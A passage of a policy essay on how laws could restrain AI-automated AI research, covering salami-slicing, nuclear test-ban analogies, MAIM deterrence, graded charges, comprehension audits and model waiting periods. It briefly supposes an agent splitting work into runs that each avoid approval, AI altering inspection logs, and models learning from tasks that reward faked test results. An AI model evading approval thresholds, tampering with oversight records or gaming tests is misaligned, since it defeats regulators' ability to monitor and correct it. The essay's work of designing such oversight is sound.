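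harm per step × (steps she can undo + steps she expects to prevent) > cost of acting

Suppose each step does 3 units of harm and enforcement does 20, through litigation and lost cooperation. No single step justifies enforcement. If enforcement would also undo the earlier steps, the enforcer should act at the seventh, when the total harm reaches 21. If it can only prevent future steps, past harm doesn't count, and she should act only if she expects at least seven more. In that case, a company that persuades her each time that this step is the last will never face enforcement.

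Much of AI research can't be undone. A regulator can order a company to delete a model, but the staff will remember what they learned while building it. The decision to intervene therefore depends mostly on a forecast of where the research will lead, and the case for acting is strongest at the beginning, when each step looks least serious.

Schelling noticed that people probe a boundary less if the other side sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to. If each small step carries a 10% chance of a serious penalty, the chance of taking twenty steps unpunished is about 12% (0.9²⁰). A regulator can get much of the same effect, without the unfairness of punishing companies at random, by choosing at random which companies to inspect and treating all the violators it catches alike.

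### Why "none" holds better than "a little"

Schelling's other answer was to choose a better line. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he asked how enemies who can hardly talk to each other agree on limits in war. Each side has to pick a limit it expects the other to recognise, which is easier when one limit stands out from the alternatives. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. They might have settled on allowing gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but any such rule would have raised questions about what counted, while "no gas" raised hardly any.

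A limit of zero is also less vulnerable to the sorites argument than other limits, because everybody can see that something has started when a company goes from none to one.

Nuclear testing gives a rough comparison. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from earthquake recordings. A common approximation is

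magnitude ≈ constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.85, so a 150-kiloton test could be estimated at anywhere from 81 to 277 kilotons. The constant also depends on the rock, and shock waves from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan travelled better than those from Nevada. The negotiators had expected some trouble and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

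In the 1980s the Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the recordings were consistent with Soviet compliance. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure each other's tests. In the meantime they carried out hundreds of tests below the limit.

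When negotiators worked on a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, some nuclear powers first wanted to allow very small ones. Their proposed limits ranged from a few pounds of explosive power to a few hundred tons. They settled on zero, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion. The treaty has never come into force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025.

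This is weaker evidence for a zero limit than it looks, because the Cold War had ended and the older nuclear powers could check their weapons with computer simulations. The 150-kiloton limit may also have held quite well. But it didn't convince each side that the other was complying, since every large test raised the same question about measurement. A zero limit has a similar problem. American officials said in 2019 that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests, which are hard to detect from abroad. But that dispute was about whether an explosion had happened at all, and nobody could defend a test by saying it was only slightly over the limit.

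### How one step changes the next

The sorites argument treats all steps as alike. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh instead identified several ways a first decision can make a second one more likely, even among people who support the first and oppose the second.

One reason salami-slicing works is that the first step can make the second cheaper. A city that puts up street cameras for a limited purpose can later add recording or face recognition at little extra cost, and voters who objected mainly to the expense may stop objecting. Likewise, a laboratory that builds software for agents to start small experiments has already paid most of the cost of letting them start large ones.

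Attitudes can also change, because many people take legality as a sign that something is acceptable. If a regulator lets companies automate 50 tasks and nothing goes wrong for a year, 60 will look less alarming, although that year may be poor evidence of what happens at 60. People also find small changes too trivial to fight over, so a legislature may be able to make a policy change in five steps that it could never have made in one. And a first step can create supporters, such as companies whose income depends on it.

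Either side can use these arguments. Volokh also discussed gun registration, which some owners resist because a list of guns would make confiscation easier. Similarly, a law that required laboratories to log all their agents' research would make a later ban much easier to enforce. A company that could accept the logs themselves might rationally oppose them for that reason. Whether one step leads to the next depends on the institutions involved. The 14-day limit on embryo research stayed in place for decades, partly because changing it requires a vote in Parliament.

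### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

The most direct argument about salami-slicing in AI research concerns two rival states with no regulator above them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects if these became dangerous enough to upset the balance of power. The sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

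The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, criticised this proposal in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The team sets three conditions for the line in any system of deterrence. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, others must be able to observe the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is. The team calls the lack of such a line the main weakness of MAIM.

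In a social media post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks suggested a line, giving the example of a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expected the process to take months and thought that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI answers that this is about the latest possible moment to react, and that some people expect the process to move too fast for any response. Before then, a state could advance in increments, and its rival would struggle at every point to show that it had crossed the line. The team expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to rise smoothly.

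Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities a model would need for such research, creates other difficulties. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if no one intended it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to track these changes.

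*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The argument may not be fully circular, since a state can see large data centres from space and could base its first demands on those. But it can't see how much of the work inside them is done by AI. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration, and a hostile intelligence service would presumably do worse.

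Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A vague line may be better than the alternatives, and some states keep their lines vague on purpose. MIRI itself mentions American policy on Taiwan, which leaves open what the United States would do. Vagueness can discourage a rival from probing, as Schelling saw, but it also helps two governments misread each other, which is a serious drawback when the response may be an attack.

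MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories are easier to monitor than research methods. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI, and people who want those benefits soon will think the delay is not worth it.

### What a law on AI research would have to add up

Inside one country, a regulator can demand records, so it can use the methods that counter splitting. Suppose a law requires approval for any project on which AI agents use more than 100 units of computing power. The regulator would need to add up four things.

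The first is time. If the limit applied to calendar months, a laboratory could use 100 units on March 31 and another 100 on April 1. The opinion in *Ratzlaf* mentions taxpayers who made a gift on December 31, at the largest amount exempt from reporting, and repeated it the next day. A running total over the previous twelve months would prevent this.

Splitting work across teams is harder to prevent, because a company can create more teams if each has its own allowance. The Irish forest rule failed in a similar way because it tracked applicants rather than the land being damaged. In AI research, the closest equivalent to the land is the future model that the work will improve. A law could add up all agent work that contributes to the same new model, whichever team did it. This works well for training and testing that model, but badly for general discoveries, which may end up in every model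 the company makes.

Different AI models also have to count together. A company could otherwise use one model for half of a project and a slightly altered copy for the other half. (Small updates raise a related question under a waiting period.)

Finally, the law would have to cover affiliates and contractors. FinCEN presumes that companies with the same owner are separate, which makes sense when banks have millions of business customers. An AI regulator would deal with a handful of groups, all with good lawyers and much better information than the regulator has. She could presume that affiliates are one company unless they prove otherwise. But she can't fairly count a genuine competitor's work toward a company's limit, even if the danger grows with the total across companies. She would have to lower the limit for everyone, as Ireland might have had to do in the Burren.

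All this needs a record of every substantial agent run, with its date, the computing power it used, the model and version, the company that paid, the person who approved it, and the future model it was meant to improve. Someone other than the laboratory should supply part of this record. Cash reporting works as well as it does because the bank, rather than the customer, files the report. Cloud providers could report how much computing power their customers use, though this would be less useful for tracking a company like Google that owns its data centres.

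A ban on deliberate splitting would still be useful against schemes that no one foresaw, but it might have a gap. Suppose an employee tells an agent to finish a project quickly, and the agent divides the work into runs that don't individually need approval. No person planned the split, so a prosecutor may be unable to prove that anyone split the work on purpose. The Irish approach would avoid this problem because the total would be over the limit no matter who or what divided the work.

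### Finding another zero

Schelling's reasoning suggests that the most stable rule would be no AI at all in AI research. That might have been possible several years ago, but Anthropic now says that AI writes most of its code, and programmers everywhere use some form of code completion.

Governments can agree to end an established practice, as they did with nuclear testing after some 2,000 tests. But the main nuclear powers could give up testing and keep their weapons, whereas a laboratory without AI tools would lose much of its speed at once. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect, because the explosion shakes the ground for thousands of miles, while an engineer can run a freely available model on a laptop without anyone outside the room knowing.

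At the opposite end of the scale, "fully automated" is as easy to recognise in principle as "none", which is probably why Hendrycks chose it as the line. But it is a poor line for stopping gradual automation, because a company that keeps one person in the process never reaches it.

The remaining option is to find a narrower activity that no laboratory does yet, or that laboratories could easily give up, and ban it entirely. For example, a law could forbid any AI system to begin training a more capable successor unless a named person has approved that particular run. This is close to the red line that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. A single unapproved run would be a violation, however small its effect. Approval could still become a formality, so the rule would do more to ensure a record of who decided than to ensure a good decision.

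A law could also forbid AI systems from altering the logs that inspectors use to calculate the totals. This would make every limit that depends on adding up the slices easier to enforce. Companies would lose little by obeying, since a laboratory has few good reasons to let an agent rewrite records of its own work.

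## Restrictions that grow with the share of research AI does

A ban on unapproved training runs or on altering logs would not affect most AI research assistance. A legislature can restrain the rest without banning it by writing a graded restriction, which requires a laboratory to do more or pay more as it hands more of its research to AI.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

The law professor Adam Kolber made the general case for such rules in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch, because a gradual change in conduct produces a gradual change in the legal result. Under a bumpy law, a tiny change in conduct can transform the result, while other, larger changes make no difference.

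Kolber's examples include negligence and self-defence. A driver who took slightly too little care may owe the person she injured millions of dollars, but with slightly more care she would have owed nothing. A man who defended himself with a little more force than the court thinks necessary may go to prison for years, although slightly less force would not have been a crime. Kolber accepts that the law has to draw lines but denies that crossing one must have such dramatic effects, since courts could give lighter punishments to people who barely cross it.

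His argument applies where harm rises gradually. If a laboratory where AI leads 51% of the research is hardly more dangerous than one where it leads 49%, a rule that stops only the first treats nearly identical cases very differently. It also rewards laboratories for stopping just short of the line, as French firms did at 49 employees. Kolber (2020), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, adds that smoothing reduces the harm from badly placed lines. A legislature that sets a ban at 50% when it should have chosen 40% makes a serious mistake, but a gradual charge that is slightly too low at 40% does much less damage.

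Kolber also complains that scholars argue about how to classify conduct without saying what should follow from the classification. People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement "has begun" often make the same mistake.

Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, observes that criminal law is full of jumps, even though fairness and proportionality seem to favour punishments that change smoothly. But jumps have practical advantages. A court applying a single line only has to decide whether a driver crossed it, not how careless the driver was. A single line also gives people better notice, because "stay below 50%" is easier to follow than a formula. And bargaining already smooths many jumps, because cases near the line often settle somewhere in between. A driver with an even chance of losing a $1 million case, for example, may settle for about $500,000.

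Notice and bargaining matter less for AI research. A law would mainly affect about six companies, which can afford lawyers who understand a formula, and private settlements would let the best negotiators set their own limits. Simplicity is a stronger argument, because a graded rule requires someone to measure how much of the research is automated.

### Three ways to grade a rule

A law could sort laboratories into tiers by how much of their research AI leads. For example, it might require every laboratory to report its share, and add outside audits above 25%, approval for each large project above 50%, and permanent on-site inspectors above 75%. But the share depends heavily on how much AI help counts. Anthropic rates its tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026)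 note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic would be in the second tier if only the work Claude led counted, and in the fourth if collaboration counted too.

A charge would work more like a fuel tax. The regulator would measure the computing power used in experiments that AI agents direct, and the company would pay at a rate that rises with the amount. No one would have to decide what level a laboratory had reached, and the company would have a reason to cut the least useful of these experiments.

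The rate would be hard to set. On the chart Willison reproduced, OpenAI's median researcher spent about four times as much on agents in late August 2026 as in June. That spending isn't the same as computing power for experiments, but if the two rise together, a rate chosen in spring would be badly out of date by autumn. The charge would also shrink as laboratories learned to run the same experiments with less computing power.

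Oversight can also grow with autonomy. A National Law Review article on AI governance suggests classifying systems by how independently they operate. A model that drafts emails would need little more than ordinary supervision, but one allowed to change its own code would need close, documented supervision. A company would also need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

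A named senior employee would be responsible for each highly autonomous system, with the authority to stop it and enough understanding to know when to do so. The idea comes from financial regulation, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. It fails when the named person has more to watch than she can follow, because she can still sign the forms without really supervising the system.

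These rules would depend on information that companies rarely publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, offers a taxonomy of self-improvement activity and policy options meant to work well whether AI develops quickly or slowly. A graded rule has a similar appeal, since its duties would grow only as fast as automation did. But Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI's ideas improve models. Legislators would need the first figure to set tiers and the second to set a charge. The third would probably track the danger best, but it is the hardest to establish.

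CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the share of research that AI does comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Existing transparency laws don't focus on measuring this share. A law whose restrictions grow with it would therefore have to start with compulsory reporting, even for laboratories that automate very little.

### Levels of self-improvement

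Legislators who want tiers could borrow a published scale. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions, defines five levels, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. At the lowest level, an AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. At the highest, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI.

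One system can fit several of these levels at once. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system for robots and other AI agents with bodies. The system improves external material, such as stored skills, without changing the underlying model. The paper places it at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. A law could assign the system to the highest level it reaches, but then a single automated choice about what to learn next might move a mostly conventional project up a level.

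The step to the highest level can be very small. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) uses a scale from L0 to L5 and separates changes to what a system can do from changes to the mechanism that improves it, such as its training objective or its rule for selecting updates. A change to the mechanism counts only if the system keeps it for later rounds. For example, an agent that tries a different sequence of practice tasks once has only run an experiment. If it saves the sequence as the new default, it has revised the improvement process, and an inspector would have to find that one saved setting to detect the change.

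A single scale can also hide differences within a laboratory. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) measures self-improvement along three dimensions, one of which is how much of the loop the system runs without outside intervention, and warns that one can rise without the others. The Chinese team behind the small open model *ZGCM-1* (2026) used AI agents throughout its development. Nine core contributors rated the agents as more autonomous in running experiments, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms. An average of these ratings would hide the fact that people still made the decisions that matter most for control.

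A high level of autonomy is not always dangerous, since a laboratory can give a lot of freedom to agents that improve nothing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise separates a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence that it improves.

Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science (*Could AI ever build itself?*) that the Chinese scale describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Writers haven't settled on a vocabulary either. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, charted the terms used since Irving John Good and found that most appear only once. Legislators can take ideas from these scales, but they would have to write their own definitions and say how to classify mixed cases.

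### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues would measure what people understand about the research instead of how much of it AI does. Anthropic's definition of a task that Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise the work but not to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving work without understanding it is meaningless, so signatures alone can't satisfy the 2024 Beijing red line. They also point out that the companies give automation figures without saying at what level the risk becomes excessive. If a team can't explain its own work, a regulator has a definite reason to intervene.

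In a comprehension audit, independent auditors question people about a "contribution", a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. Purpose and effect define a contribution, so a single one may include hundreds of agent runs. A company would gain little by splitting a project into small runs, because whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it.

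The auditors, preferably outsiders who spend months inside the company, choose a contribution and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. Participants may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers.

The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the research process, and have a good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. It doesn't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field understands. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. To discourage last-minute study, the auditors also look for evidence that someone understood the work when the team approved it.

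In one fictional case from the paper, a team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The auditor asks what happens when a run stops early, and the team lead says the software excludes it from the ranking. A colleague then opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails the audit, even though a person reviewed every change and all the automatic checks passed.

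In another invented case, an engineer can't explain an odd benchmark result, but he can list the likely causes and say why he moved on. His analysis is flawed, but his team still passes the audit, with advice, because the audit tests understanding rather than scientific judgement.

After a failure, the team must pause development of the contribution, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The restrictions grow as staff understand less of the research, so a laboratory could automate 80% of its research without penalty if its staff still understood the work, while another could fail at 30%.

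Auditors would check only a sample. If a fraction p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous gap, unless auditors have warning signs to guide them to it.

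Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that people are reading code less carefully. They studied 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that do AI work. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet among changes without such traces, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80%.

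Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may therefore be paying as much attention as before but spreading it over more code. This fits the main concern in the paper, that volume will overwhelm human oversight before AI's work becomes too difficult for experts to follow. But comments are an indirect sign of understanding, and open-source projects may differ from leading laboratories.

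Randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which the paper cites, provide more direct evidence. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

Nobody has yet conducted a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would take two auditors about 1,000 hours and the laboratory's staff about 150. One test would be whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot could show whether audits are practical and consistent, but if the staff kept passing, it wouldn't show whether they understood their work or the questions were too easy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither promise covers testing what employees understand.

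The audit also requires someone to draw a line for how much understanding is enough, and a company under pressure might want auditors to accept slightly vaguer answers each year. Understanding also doesn't guarantee a safe pace, because in Burtsev's model people can stay closely involved while the feedback loop is strong.

### One laboratory under three rules

To compare the alternatives, suppose a laboratory increases the AI-led share of its research from 20% to 60%, and each rule at its most severe costs the laboratory $100 million a year. These figures are illustrative.

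- A ban forbids AI from leading more than 50% of the research, with a penalty of $100 million a year.
- The four tiers described earlier cost $1 million a year up to 25%, $10 million up to 50%, $40 million up to 75% and $100 million above that.
- A continuous charge, in millions of dollars a year, equals 0.01 × (AI-led share in per cent)².

For simplicity, the charge uses the AI-led share in place of computing power.

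| Rule | At 20% | At 60% | Most the laboratory can save by reporting five points too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 50% | Nothing | Cut back to 50%, or pay $100 million | $100 million, between 50% and 55% |
| Four tiers | Report its share ($1 million) | Outside audits and project approvals ($40 million) | $30 million, between 50% and 55% |
| Continuous charge | Pay $4 million | Pay $36 million | $5.75 million, at 60% |

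A laboratory where AI does 52% of the research but that reports 47% saves $100 million under the ban, $30 million under the tiers and about $5 million under the charge. If the true share is 60%, underreporting by the same five points saves nothing under the ban or the tiers, because both treat 55% and 60% the same. Only the charge rewards underreporting at every level, and the reward is always small.

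Lying is easier to deter when the laboratory gains little from it. Suppose inspectors catch one false report in five and the fine is $50 million, so a laboratory that lies can expect to lose $10 million. Under the charge, lying would save it less than that even at a share of 100%. Under the tiers, a laboratory with a share just above 50% would still profit from lying. Under the ban, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to make lying unprofitable.

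Honest errors also matter less under the charge. If inspectors overestimate the share by five points, a laboratory at 48% may face a $100 million penalty under the ban but would overpay by only about $5 million under the charge.

### Whether a gradual burden ever stops anything

Four tiers need three lines, and nobody can explain why the first is at 25% and not 26%. But the exact position matters less than it would if crossing the line triggered a ban, because a laboratory that crosses 25% faces an extra $9 million in costs instead. This holds only if the duties rise in modest steps. If project approvals took six months, a laboratory in a close race might fear the 50% line almost as much as a ban.

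A charge avoids these lines but requires more measurement. Under a ban at 50%, a regulator can largely ignore a laboratory that is clearly near 20%. Under a charge, the regulator needs a figure for every laboratory every year. Rough estimates may be enough, because an error of a point or two barely changes the charge, but a consistent bias would still favour companies that know how to classify their work. Tiers are a reasonable compromise, because the regulator only has to place each laboratory in a broad range.

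A more serious objection is that a gradual burden may never stop anyone. In the example, moving from 60% to 61% adds $1.21 million to the charge, and even the last step, from 99% to 100%, adds only $1.99 million. A laboratory that gains $2 million from each additional percentage point would automate everything. The last tasks, which speed up research the most, may be worth the most. To stop the laboratory from automating them, the charge would have to rise faster than their value, and the laboratory knows that value much better than the regulator does.

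The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a fixed limit is safer than a price when harm rises steeply compared with the cost of complying. AI research meets that condition if people who fear self-sustaining acceleration are right. People can also take a charge as permission. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it.

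Supporters of grading can reply that a scale may end in a prohibition. The highest tier in the example could be a ban above 75%, with the same $100 million penalty. Crossing that line would raise a laboratory's costs from $40 million to $100 million, a smaller jump than under the single ban. Outside auditors would have been inspecting the laboratory since AI's share of its research reached 25%, so the regulator would have at least months of records, and perhaps years, to judge whether it had crossed the line. Because each tier takes effect automatically, the regulator also wouldn't have to decide whether each small step was worth contesting.

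The prohibition need not depend on a percentage either. Burtsev's turning point would be the natural place for the prohibition if anyone could measure that point. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A ban on those activities would therefore require laboratories to give up little today, and it would have some of the stability of a limit of zero.

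The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation that announced a research project on self-improvement in August 2026, noted that nobody has agreed which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Those responses run roughly from mildest to most severe, and a graded law would attach a signal to each. The law should include the pause from the beginning, because a legislature that enacts only the lower tiers will later have to negotiate the pause with laboratories where AI already does 70% of the research and that have built their businesses around it.

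## Waiting periods before a new model may help build the next

Unlike a law with tiers or a charge, a waiting period does not require an estimate of how much of the research AI does, and laboratories can dispute any such estimate. Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period, which he calls a "speed limit", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), a November 30 essay that outlines five principles for a law on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay had already suggested a speed limit, but only as a possible subject for global talks.

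### What companies could and couldn't do

Amodei sets out the continuum problem in a passage reprinted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He describes recursive self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", ranging from AI writing code for filtering data to models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding, which he calls "full RSI". He wants a principled line somewhere in between, and suggests that companies wait before using a much better model to improve the next one.

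Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls it an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who waits | Companies at or near the frontier | Anthropic |
| How long | 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially | 14 days, which Anthropic may extend |
| Trigger | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier of capabilities |
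| Forbidden during the wait | Using the model to make future frontier models more capable | Using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable |
| Still allowed | Older models, and other uses of the new one | Older models, and safety, security and alignment work with the new one |
| Who checks | Presumably the agency and the outside evaluators that the law would also require | Anthropic |

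A regulator applying the legal version would need to know when a model finished training and what the company has used it for since, but not whether AI did 40% or 70% of a project. Counting the days would be as easy as it is under the 14-day rule for embryos. A laboratory that has automated nearly everything would wait as long as one that uses AI only to draw charts, although the wait would slow the first laboratory much more.

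For the same reason, the wait alone would not prevent full RSI. On the 91st day a company could let the model design its successor without any human help. The successor would have to wait too, so a new model could build the next only every few months. Evaluators would have that time to study each new model, and under another of Amodei's principles the government could block a model it found too dangerous.

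### How much a wait slows the loop

As an illustration, suppose each generation of models is 1.5 times as capable as the last and takes T months to build. If a laboratory has to wait w months before it can use each new model to build the next, then

yearly growth in capability = 1.5^(12 / (T + w))

The exponent is the number of generations in a year. At four months a generation, a laboratory without a wait completes three generations and becomes 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as capable. A three-month wait stretches each cycle to seven months, so the laboratory becomes only about 2.0 times as capable in a year. Suppose AI has made research so fast that a generation takes half a month. Without a wait, the laboratory completes 24 generations in a year and becomes about 17,000 times as capable. With the same three-month wait, it becomes only four times as capable.

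| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 3.0 times | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Half a month | 17,000 times | 160 times | 7.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Almost no time | No limit | 39,000 times | 11 times | 5.1 times |

The last row gives the ceiling that each wait imposes, however fast AI becomes at research. The ceiling is low for a wait of two or three months, but so high for Anthropic's 14 days that it hardly matters. The table therefore supports Amodei's claim that a wait can keep the loop from running out of control, but only if the wait is about as long as the one he proposes for the law.

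These figures depend on three strong assumptions: every generation brings the same gain, every new model triggers the wait and, most importantly, nothing improves while the laboratory waits. In reality, its staff would keep working and older models would stay in use. Suppose the older models take a month to build a generation that the newest model could build in half a month. By using them without interruption, the laboratory could complete 12 generations a year and increase capability about 130-fold (1.5¹²). That is far less than the 17,000-fold increase without the wait, but far more than the fourfold increase with it.

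Mikhail Burtsev's model of the feedback loop, in which research also continues during delays, supports a similar warning. A waiting period lengthens the delay before better AI speeds up research, but it doesn't change the reproduction number, which determines whether the loop sustains itself. With his starting values and a reproduction number of 1.05, adding three months to the delay slows the growth of a laboratory's lead by only about 2%.

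Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model. He assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he considers generous. On his median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept the rule throughout. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

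Anthropic has also postponed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. He estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. So a short wait that keeps the best model out of research may achieve more than a longer delay to a training run.

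### Which models have to wait

"Significantly greater capabilities" is a vague trigger, so the sorites argument applies to it. Suppose the law defines "significantly" as 10% better on an agreed set of tests, and a laboratory improves its research model by 3% every week. If inspectors compare each version with the one before, no version ever has to wait, yet after a year the model is about 4.7 times as capable (1.03⁵²). The regulator can account for cumulative gains by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait. The fourth update would then trigger the rule, because four gains of 3% compound to 12.6%.

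A fixed wait also gives laboratories a reason to do the opposite and combine several advances into one new model. In the illustration with half-month generations, suppose a laboratory makes three improvements before it declares a new model finished. Each cycle takes four and a half months, including one three-month wait. In a year, the laboratory completes eight improvements instead of about three and a half, and its capability grows about 26-fold instead of fourfold. Evaluators would also find the larger jumps harder to assess.

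The law could make both strategies pointless by matching the wait to the size of the gain:

wait in days = 90 × log(gain) / log(1.5)

A model 1.5 times as capable as the last would wait 90 days. After three such improvements, a model would be 3.4 times as capable and would wait 270 days, while a 3% update would wait between six and seven days. Since the waits for small updates add up to the wait for one large update, a laboratory would gain nothing by splitting or combining updates. But the waits would have to run one after another, because the waits for ten small updates could otherwise run at the same time and all finish within a week.

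This formula requires an accurate measurement of every update, and a gain of 3% may be smaller than the error in the tests. The formula would also give companies a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. A simpler rule would bar companies from using any version less than 90 days old for capability research. Inspectors would need only a date, and nobody would have to define "significantly". Lifland's estimates assume a rule close to this one.

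The simpler rule also has drawbacks. Researchers would have to keep using a version with a known fault for up to three months after someone had fixed it. If the fault were that the model deceives its users, the rule would keep the more dangerous version in use. An exception for urgent repairs would help, but someone would have to decide which updates counted as repairs.

Neither rule makes clear whose frontier matters. A company that trails its competitors can greatly improve its models without advancing the industry's frontier, so under wording like Anthropic's it might never have to wait. That may be acceptable while it is far behind, but two companies with similarly capable models could easily disagree about which was ahead. Much of the evidence would be secret, since the strongest models are often unreleased.

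A waiting period also needs a defined start. Developers train models in several stages and save copies along the way. Read literally, Anthropic's promise covers the 14 days after training, so the company could use a nearly finished copy for research beforehand. It could also train the model further after the waiting period began, or improve it without any training by giving it better tools. To prevent this, a law could cover unfinished copies, restart the waiting period after any further training, and require tests of the model together with its tools. But the more kinds of changes the law covers, the more often routine engineering will trigger a wait.

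### Safety research during the wait

Anthropic has good reason to exempt safety work from the waiting period. The exemption lets its staff use the new model to look for security flaws, and study the model's behaviour, before it helps build anything more powerful. Without the exemption, the people responsible for making the next model safe would lose the best available tool during the wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own software, and according to Parekh, Anthropic's own models found a large share of them.

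But the same work can serve both purposes. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional (2026) that research on alignment and on how models work internally can also make models more capable. Anthropic says it is improving its training data and simulated training tasks to produce better-aligned models. Suppose a new model finds that some of these tasks reward faked test results, and removes them. The next model will probably cheat less, and it may also be a better programmer because it learned from sounder examples.

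Anthropic's rule depends on what the research is "aimed at", so an inspector has to judge its purpose, as prosecutors do when someone splits cash deposits. Adding updates together doesn't help with that. A regulator could instead limit the total computing power that a new model may use on exempt work during the wait. This would stop a company from exempting its whole research programme by calling it safety work, but it would also restrict real safety work.

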